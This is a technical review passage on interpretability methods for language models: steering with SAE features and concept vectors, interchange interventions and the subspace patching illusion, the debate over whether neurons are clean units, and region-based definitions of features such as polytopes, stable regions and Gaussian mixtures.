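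The pattern did not hold on Qwen3-8B. Of 113 features, 98 reached the threshold at some strength, and among those the correlation between crowding and strength was about 0.01. Over all 113 it was +0.275, because the 15 features that never reached the threshold tended to be in crowded neighbourhoods. Crowding did predict whether a feature could steer at all, but in the opposite direction to what the Gemma results would suggest. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's training, in which features compete to be active across a whole batch of tokens, so the decoder's geometry may be a weaker guide to what features do. But the Llama SAE also came from that kind of training and still had a weak correlation in the usual direction, so this can't be the full explanation. Khan and colleagues also mention that the Qwen training filtered out some unusually large activations.

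### Predicting side effects

Duan tried to predict the side effects for 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, he added the decoder vector at the last token of many Wikipedia passages, at a strength of 1. He measured how consistently this affected the logits, which he calls stability, and how many features in a later layer changed in activation by more than 0.05, which he calls collateral spread.

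A linear regression combined predictors from four groups of statistics: the geometry of the SAE's vectors, how the feature activates, which features tend to activate with it, and the direct effect of its decoder vector on the logits. It left out the size of the feature's activations. Duan then tested the predictions on held-out features, steering on new passages with those predicted to be cleanest and messiest.

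The table's first two columns of numbers are rank correlations between predicted and measured values. The last two compare the groups predicted to be clean and messy, with collateral spread divided by the size of the effect on the logits. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Predicting stability | Predicting collateral | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, clean vs messy |
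|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.486 vs 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.682 vs 0.707 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | 0.174 vs 0.214 (n.s.) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | 0.220 vs 0.212 (n.s.) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

The correlations are reasonably good, and in all four models they are higher than those for predictions based on how often or how strongly a feature is active. The practical gain is smaller. The features predicted to be clean did better on both collateral change and stability only in GPT-2 small, and the collateral result there was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, choosing the predicted-clean features reduced collateral change per unit of effect by about a quarter but had no detectable effect on stability.

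The best single predictor of collateral spread also varied between models. In GPT-2 small it was crowding, with a correlation of 0.466, while in Pythia and Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits. So you would have to refit the prediction for every new model and SAE. Together with Khan and colleagues' result, the GPT-2 small result suggests a trade-off in which crowded features are easy to steer but disturb more of the model, though the two results come from different models.

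A strength of 1 is also low for steering. When Duan doubled it in GPT-2 small, the advantage in stability remained but the one in collateral effects weakened. He counted side effects with a second SAE, so the count leaves out any that this SAE fails to detect because of absorption.

### Why one vector works on some inputs and not others

Gemma and Llama had low stability even for the features predicted to be clean, which fits a common complaint that a steering vector works on one prompt and fails on the next. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the idealisation that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular.

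Take an input with representation $r$, and let $r_c$ be a representation from which the model would write fluent text with the target concept in it. The ideal steering vector for this input is the difference $v_d = r_c - r$, whose direction they call the axis. A real steering vector comes from averaging over many other inputs, so it will be somewhat off. It splits into

$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp},$$

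where the first part points along the axis and the second is at right angles to it. The first part moves the input towards $r_c$. Whether the second part helps depends on its direction around the axis. In some directions it contains more of the target concept than of all the others together, and the concept appears at a low strength. In other directions the other concepts win, and the target appears late or not at all. Gao and colleagues call the favourable directions sensitive sectors. (To make this manageable, they reduce the space around the axis to a plane, which gives the cylinder.)

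Each input has its own axis and sectors, so the same vector can fall in a sensitive sector for one input but not for another.

Gao and colleagues also prove that you can't reliably work out the sectors from the axis and the steering vector. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. For example, if three concepts in two dimensions have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, a difference of $(0.6, 0.8)$ could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. The sectors may differ between these two cases.

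They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, at two layers of each. In one test, they gradually shrank $v_{\perp}$. As it shrank, the concept took more strength to appear, but the text stayed coherent for longer. In another test, they compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If the axis determined the sectors, inputs with similar axes should need similar strengths. The correlation between the similarity of the axes and the difference in strength was −0.034, which was not significant.

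I find the first of these results more informative than the second, because a noisy judge or a badly estimated axis would also produce a near-zero correlation.

You can split any vector into $v_{\text{axis}}$ and $v_{\perp}$, so the split itself can't fail. The first test shows that the perpendicular part both brings out the concept and breaks the text.

The most direct evidence for sectors comes from single inputs. Gao and colleagues optimised vectors to make the model produce a particular sentence, used them to define an axis and a plane, and mapped how well the model predicted the sentence at points all around the axis. In the example they show, the directions in which the model predicted the sentence well or badly stayed nearly the same along the axis, which the algebra does not guarantee.

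A simpler explanation for unreliable steering is that the later layers respond differently in different contexts, as Hoang and colleagues measured. The two explanations are compatible, but the second leaves more room for prediction. The proof covers only predictions from the axis and the steering vector. Someone who can run the model can also compute the gradient for the input in question without knowing the sectors.

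### Cleaning up a concept vector

If the perpendicular part of a vector holds both useful and harmful components, it makes sense to keep the useful ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to do this for supervised vectors. They take one set of examples with a concept and one without, and score each SAE feature by the difference between its average activations in the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances within them. A high score means the feature separates the sets reliably. They then multiply the activations of the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$, rebuild all the activations, add back the reconstruction error, and compute the concept vector as usual.

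For the difference in means, the result has a simple form. If $w$ is the ordinary vector, $K$ the set of chosen features and $\Delta_j$ the difference in feature $j$'s average activation, the new vector is

$$w' = w + (m - 1) \sum_{j \in K} \Delta_j d_j.$$

When $m = 1$, nothing changes. As $m$ grows, the chosen features dominate the irrelevant ones, which the method leaves in place. Zhao and colleagues tried values of $m$ from 10 to 100.

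The table shows how many percentage points steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25 added to the share of answers with the desired behaviour. The experiment used 50 prompts per concept.

| Concept | Difference in means | Denoised | Linear probe | Denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Myopic reward (preferring quick rewards) | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
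| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

Denoising helped in all twelve comparisons, by nine points on average for the probe and almost seven for the difference in means. Many of the individual gains are small, and a two-point gain amounts to one prompt. The denoised vectors had two extra settings to tune, with up to 35 combinations per concept, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning.

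As a check, Zhao and colleagues amplified features outside the top $k$. Steering usually got worse, as expected if those features are noise. Sometimes it hardly changed, which they attribute to concepts being spread across several SAE features, some of them outside the chosen set. Chanin and colleagues described the same problem, which limits how well any method can clean a vector by sorting features into relevant and irrelevant ones. Denoising also made little difference to how relevant Zhao and colleagues rated the successful answers to the topic. They did not report a test like MMLU or GSM8K, which would show whether a cleaner vector also does less damage to the model's other abilities.

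## Whether a feature is a unit the model itself uses

If adding a vector for refusal makes a model refuse, with few side effects, this shows for certain only that the vector changes the output. The model may normally carry information about refusal along some other direction. Even if it does use this one, the vector might blend several things that the model represents separately, so it would not be one of the model's own units.

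Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability research, separate such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next rung up. The lowest rung is correlation. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, you can decode refusal from that layer. The middle rung is intervention, which includes steering. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, you know that the intervention works under the conditions you tested. You can't yet say that you've found *the* refusal mechanism, or expect the effect to hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The top rung concerns single cases, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had jailbroken it.

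### Swapping values between two inputs

An interchange intervention is a stricter test than ordinary steering because the experimenter has to predict a specific answer. Suppose you think a feature holds the country a city is in. You run the model on a sentence about Paris (the base input) and one about Tokyo (the source input). Then you run the Paris sentence again, but replace the feature's value with its value from the Tokyo sentence. If the sentence asks for the local language, the model should now answer Japanese. If it asks for the city's first letter, the answer should still be P.

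For a feature that is a direction $d$ of length 1, the swap is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + d\,d^\top (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}}).$$

It sets the component along $d$ to its value on the source input and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

A steering vector for Japan can do well on AXBENCH by making the model write about Japan, but a country feature has to produce the right answer for every pair of cities and leave other questions about the city unaffected. There is no strength to tune, because the two inputs determine how far the activation moves. If they have the same value along $d$, the activation doesn't change. Anthropic's "spider" and "ant" experiment also had a definite right answer, six legs, but the researchers exchanged components within one activation instead of taking them from a second input.

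Information about countries probably takes up more than one dimension, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. It represents a $k$-dimensional subspace by a matrix $V$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and replaces $dd^\top$ in the formula with $VV^\top$. It performs the swap on many pairs of inputs and adjusts $V$ by gradient descent to make the model give the predicted answers as often as possible. The model's weights stay frozen. The experimenter then tests the subspace on new pairs.

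The training objective of distributed alignment search (DAS) depends only on the output, so DAS may find a subspace that produces the right answers through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen. A network with three neurons illustrates how. Its input is a single number $u$, its neurons take the values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (u, 0, u)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $u$. The input affects the output only through neuron 3. Neuron 1 also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero.

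Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, so that a successful swap changes the output from 1 to 5.

| Part swapped | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction passes the test perfectly although it doesn't involve neuron 3. The two inputs differ along it because of neuron 1, but moving along it also sets neuron 2 to 2, a value it never has in normal use. Swapping both neurons completely has no effect, because neuron 2 is zero on both inputs.

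Makelov and colleagues call a direction like neuron 1 causally disconnected and one like neuron 2 dormant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proves that, under certain assumptions, the most effective illusory direction mixes a disconnected and a dormant direction equally, as this one does.

Ordinary steering gives a false positive even more easily. Adding 2 to neuron 2 changes the output from 1 to 5, whereas swapping neuron 2 between inputs correctly has no effect. Removal is also misleading, because projecting out the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ makes the output zero for every input, which wrongly suggests that the network depended on that direction. The size of the change in activation doesn't expose the illusion either, because a swap along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes. Here the swap's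 length is 2.8, half of the full difference.

The same thing happened in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Patching the direction had activated a pathway that is normally dormant in this task. They also connect the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers alter a model's weights to change a single fact.

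In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others rejected the word "illusion". According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, they hold that such effects can still be meaningful. They regard the results as discoveries about representations spread over many neurons. In their analysis, the definition of the illusion covers any patch with a component that the next weight matrix maps to zero, and ordinary activation patches have such components too.

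That objection to the definition is fair. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Almost any direction, genuine or not, lies partly in them. But the objection doesn't make the direction in the three-neuron network genuine, because that direction controls the output without being the route the network uses. Such a direction may be enough for someone who only wants control, but not for someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer.

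Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same site is a useful check on whether the model uses that direction, but it isn't conclusive on its own. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine had a larger effect than the whole activation.

### Many dictionaries for the same activations

Even when a model does use a subspace, there are many ways to divide it into features. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence rules out all the alternatives, or at least all those that differ in ways that matter. The features in a dictionary usually fail this condition. Write the SAE's reconstruction (leaving out the base vector) as $Da$, where the columns of $D$ are the decoder vectors and $a$ lists the coefficients. For any invertible matrix $R$,

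$$Da = (DR)(R^{-1}a),$$

so the dictionary $DR$ rebuilds every activation exactly as well as $D$. Asking for sparse coefficients rules out most of these alternatives, but the sparsest dictionary need not be the model's own.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that methods of this kind can miss compositional structure. Suppose a model represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, where the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. One dictionary has features for red, blue, square and circle, and two are active at a time. Another has one feature for each combination, and one is active at a time. Both rebuild the activations exactly. As with absorption, the sparsity penalty is lower for the combined features, so an SAE would learn those.

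You can't determine which dictionary is right by steering. Adding the "red" vector should produce red things, and adding the "red square" vector should produce red squares, so steering would confirm the labels in both dictionaries. Interchange interventions work somewhat better. You can turn a red square into a blue square by replacing its colour features with those from a blue circle, but not by swapping combined features.

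But that swap produces the same activation that the model has for a blue square, so it would work even if the next layer had one neuron for each combination and never handled colour by itself. To find out whether the model uses colour as a separate unit, you have to look at what the later layers do with the activation. The post raises the same objection to methods that look only at activations.

In practice, SAEs trained in different ways do find different features. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end objective changed the features that SAEs learned, and the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found varied with the dictionary's width, so even its size affects where one feature ends and another begins. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, also mentions that teams mapping the same model had reported different results.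 (Regions don't escape the problem, since different ways of drawing them can fit the same activations.)

Good labels don't show that a dictionary is the only valid one either. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure. They argue that a sparse dictionary can describe the activations accurately without establishing that its features are the only possible ones.

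### When the directions are recoverable

Joshi and colleagues cite results from 1999 and 2019 showing that unsupervised learning cannot recover the variables behind a set of data without further assumptions. Seeing the variables change can provide the extra information. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

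The sparse shift autoencoder, from a 2025 paper by Joshi and others, is one method that uses such information. It learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the changes are diverse enough, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. You would get the right directions, but you'd still have to find out what each one stands for and how strongly to add it.

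A two-dimensional example shows why diversity matters. Let $(1, 0)$ be the direction for sentiment and $(0, 1)$ the direction for topic. If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences between their activations lie along the two axes, and a method that favors sparse explanations can find both. If sentiment and topic always change together by the same amount, every difference is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, and the data contain no evidence that this direction combines sentiment and topic.

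Whether ordinary text varies enough is an empirical question, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice. The guarantee also concerns the concepts that vary between the texts, not whether the model uses them. For example, a model could represent sentiment in a direction that can be recovered perfectly but that its later layers don't use.

Joshi and colleagues discuss pragmatic interpretability, a movement that judges methods by measurable results and doesn't require them to explain the model. They see causal inference as an addition to this approach, because it can indicate when a result should carry over to new conditions. If you only want a vector that raises refusals on a fixed set of prompts, you can measure the refusals and need no further guarantee. But to rely on it against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet, you need some reason to think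 that the vector is part of how the model refuses.

### Neurons as the natural units

With MLP neurons, nobody has to choose a dictionary, because the network's own design defines them. If neuron $j$ has the value $n_j$, the MLP block adds

$$\sum_j n_j w_j$$

to the residual stream (apart from a constant in some models), where $w_j$ is the neuron's column of output weights. Steering with a neuron means adding a multiple of $w_j$. The usual objection is that too many neurons are polysemantic.

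In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had largely misread the evidence for it. One standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation.

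He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated meanings in the same neuron.

The experiments on InceptionV1 test this difference. The original model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a version with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused superposition, the smaller models should have had more neurons that each had several unrelated meanings. He reports that they instead had broader neurons, such as a single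 neuron for many kinds of car.

The figures for language models are more tentative. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had counted only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable.

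Those percentages come from different models, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress. A better comparison is GPT-2 XL itself, where he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, different criteria, or both.

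Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on the patching illusion, called the work interesting but said that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata accepts that the exact figure depends on how many weak activations you count and on what you treat as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats. A loose enough definition can count almost any mixture as one meaning, so a percentage of "clean" neurons means little until somebody tests the descriptions.

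Results from AlexNet, an older image model, also count against neurons as the units a model uses. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and understandable explanations than individual neurons did. Cammarata could perhaps attribute this to the architecture, as he does for the original InceptionV1.

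Both camps could be right about different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because saving space matters much more in the residual stream. If she is right, neurons would be good units for describing what an MLP block computes, but steering the residual stream would still require a way to decompose it.

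### Intervening on neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, has more direct evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP blocks into many "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%.

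This is some evidence that neurons are units the model uses, because the values along arbitrary directions would not normally be so sparse. If you rotated the neuron values until they looked like random Gaussian numbers, the strongest 7.8% would contain only about 38% of the squared length.

However, this figure depends heavily on which neurons are counted. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the experiment left one expert untouched, the one active on every token. Including its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

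The study then applied that limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models. The neurons needed can therefore be sparse relative to the size of the network and still be far too many for a person to follow.

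The choice of test prompts also matters, because activations that hardly affect the average loss might still be important on a rare and dangerous prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations outside the training data. Nanda has a related worry, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does when it fires together with others.

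Sparsity doesn't show whether a neuron's description is right. To test this, Tigges and colleagues had a language model simulate a neuron's activation token by token from its description. They removed the real activations and measured how much of the resulting damage the simulated ones repaired. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is closer to an interchange intervention than to ordinary steering, because the description has to supply the right value at the right token and the score depends on the output of the model under study. The result is good evidence that the model uses these neurons roughly as described, at least when they are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

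Earlier work supports the same conclusion. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful to the model. They found these circuits to be about as sparse and faithful as circuits built from SAE features.

Steering with single neurons has been less informative so far. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. A single neuron can therefore change the answer, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did, but these counts don't show whether the change is related to what normally activates the neuron. A large enough push could also have the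 same effect as adding 2 to the dormant neuron in the three-neuron network. AXBENCH has no single-neuron score to compare with the one for SAE features.

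## Features defined as regions of activation space

SAE features, differences in means and neurons' output weights all provide directions to steer along. Some researchers think a better unit is a region of activation space where activations share a meaning. On this view, the feature for films is a set of activations, and an activation has the feature if it is in that set.

The literature uses "region" in at least four senses. A polytope is a region where the network computes a single simple function. A stable region is one where moving the activation within it hardly changes the output. A Gaussian region is one where activations cluster, and a convex hull contains all weighted averages of a few landmark points. A region that meets one of these definitions need not meet the others.

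### The half-space of an SAE feature

SAE feature $j$ also has a region, the set of points where $e_j \cdot x + c_j > 0$ and the feature is therefore active. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary consists of the points where the sum is zero. The encoder vector $e_j$ sets its orientation, and the constant $c_j$ sets its position. With $e_j = (0, 1.25)$ and $c_j = -1$, the feature is active wherever the second coordinate exceeds 0.8, whatever the first coordinate is. A half-space has no centre, and because it is unbounded, most of it lies far from any activation that text would produce.

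The half-space doesn't determine the decoder vector $d_j$. Two features could have the same encoder vector and constant, and therefore the same region, but different decoder vectors, so steering with them would have different effects.

Now suppose that you have the region $R$ and nothing else. All you can compute is membership,

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in R, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

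A region's definition is enough to test whether any activation has the feature, but it doesn't include a vector to add to activations. The argument that features defined this way cannot be steered starts from this missing vector.

### Polytopes

A polytope is an intersection of half-spaces. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the polytopes formed by a network of ReLU neurons. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space in two, and is on in one half and off in the other. Together, these cuts divide the space into polytopes, some of them unbounded. Each polytope is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Later layers add more cuts, which bend where they meet the boundaries from earlier layers.

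Within one polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network reduces to one affine map,

$$f(x) = A x + b,$$

with a different $A$ and $b$ for each polytope. Take two neurons, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and let the output be $h_1 + 2h_2$. At $(3, 1)$ both neurons are on, and the output is $3x_1 - x_2 - 2 = 6$. That formula holds throughout the polytope. If you shrink the input to a quarter of its length, $(0.75, 0.25)$, the first neuron switches off and the formula becomes $2x_1 - 2x_2$, which gives 1.

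The neurons' values change from $(2, 2)$ to $(0, 0.5)$, so the next layer receives a vector pointing in a different direction, although the input's direction stayed the same. Black and colleagues see this as a problem for the idea that a direction has one meaning at every length. When they scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, its answer changed to cheetah. They admit that such near misses, which are common, also suggest that directions are at least roughly right.

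A spline code identifies each polytope by listing a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Two polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in one digit, and their affine maps are usually similar. Since the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, a single one is far too small to represent a concept. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps.

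The description is exact only for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions. GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so in such models a spline code is an approximation in which a neuron counts as on when its value is above zero.

### Whether polytopes follow meaning

Black and colleagues tested three predictions, one of which was that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several regions that each have one meaning. When they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, most clusters had a single meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked, even though the codes record only which neurons were on. But most of the directions they extracted with a standard matrix factorization also had a single meaning, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer regions to directions.

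They also expected more polytope boundaries between activations with different meanings. For pairs of images, they counted the digits in which the two spline codes differed and divided by the distance between the activations. This boundary density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

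The third prediction was less well supported. If polytope boundaries mark the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, the classifier's answer should change when a scaled activation crosses many of them. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries between the activation and the origin. When they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the answer still changed. The boundaries therefore seem to mark how far an activation can shrink before its direction changes meaning, but not how far it can grow.

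### Stable regions

An affine map can be steep. For example, the function $y = 100x$ has only one polytope, but any change in $x$ changes $y$ by 100 times as much. A stable region must also be flat, meaning that small changes to the activation have little effect on the output until the activation reaches the boundary.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, described such plateaus in GPT-2 small. They rotated an activation from an early layer in random directions without changing its length, and the next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

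They attribute the plateaus to error correction. Features in superposition interfere with each other, so the layers have to suppress the interference before it builds up. A reader objected that a model with linear features could show the same plateaus without any superposition. Heimersheim replied that some error correction still seemed necessary, though perhaps not the kind the theory predicts. He also warned that the result might mean only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

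Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided random vectors by moving between two real activations. Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations after the first layer, at the last token, for two prompts. Their measure is

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert,$$

where $F$ runs the rest of the model on the first prompt and returns the final activation. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. As $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1, the distance stayed almost flat, jumped near the middle and was almost flat again. The two activations thus appear to lie in different regions with a narrow boundary between them.

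They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines. Patching at the seventh layer instead of the first made the curves smoother but left a clear jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

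The link between regions and meaning is less certain. For prompts that differed only slightly, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, and Janiak and colleagues infer that such prompts share a region. But they divide each curve by its final value, which hides how much the output changed in total. An untrained model, which has no stable regions, also gives nearly straight lines. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that two prompts share a region.

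Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. As the activation moved from its value on one prompt to its value on a dissimilar prompt, it usually crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone changed sign.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, linked stable regions to polytopes in GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. To find the cause, they fixed the output of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks at its average over the path. Fixing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while fixing attention made little difference. The number of MLP neurons that switched on or off at each step, relative to the step's size, rose moderately at the plateau boundary. A stable region may therefore be a large group of polytopes with similar, rather flat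 maps, bounded by a zone where many polytope boundaries lie close together. Black and colleagues had proposed a similar definition of a feature.

### Natural and synthetic activations

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built synthetic activations from plausible combinations of SAE features. These lacked the plateaus, or stable regions, that surround real activations, which suggests that SAE features don't capture everything that matters about an activation.

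Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the difference in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation $x$ through a full circle,

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u \sin\theta),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1 and $u$ is a perpendicular unit vector. They passed every point of the circle through a few layers and measured how fast the result moved as $\theta$ changed. Where it moves slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together. Finlayson and colleagues call such a place a basin.

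On a circle through two natural activations, each activation lay in its own basin, with a stretch of fast movement between them. Synthetic activations usually shared a basin, even when they were drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Barrier height between two activations distinguished natural pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model.

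Natural activations also usually got longer from layer to layer, while many synthetic ones got shorter at first. After more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gradually moves them to more natural parts of the space. That would go beyond stability, which only requires a region to tolerate small errors.

A basin may still be much narrower than a concept. Even randomly chosen tokens lay in separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts.

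### Gaussian regions

A single Gaussian matches the overall spread of the activations but misses their division into basins. The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) from Shafran and colleagues' *From Directions to Regions* uses thousands of Gaussians instead. It treats each activation as if a random process had produced it in three steps:

1. Pick a region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$.
2. Draw a list $z$ of ten independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
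3. Compute $x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise.

As before, $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid and the columns of $W_k$ are its local axes. The noise is independent in each coordinate, with variances in a diagonal matrix $\Psi$ that all regions share. Region $k$ is then a Gaussian cloud, long along the local axes and thin in other directions, with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$.

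To assign an activation to a region, MFA works backwards with Bayes' theorem. The responsibility of region $k$ is the probability that it produced $x$:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$ is the density of the $k$-th Gaussian at $x$. The responsibilities add up to 1 across the Gaussians, so $x$ can belong partly to several of them.

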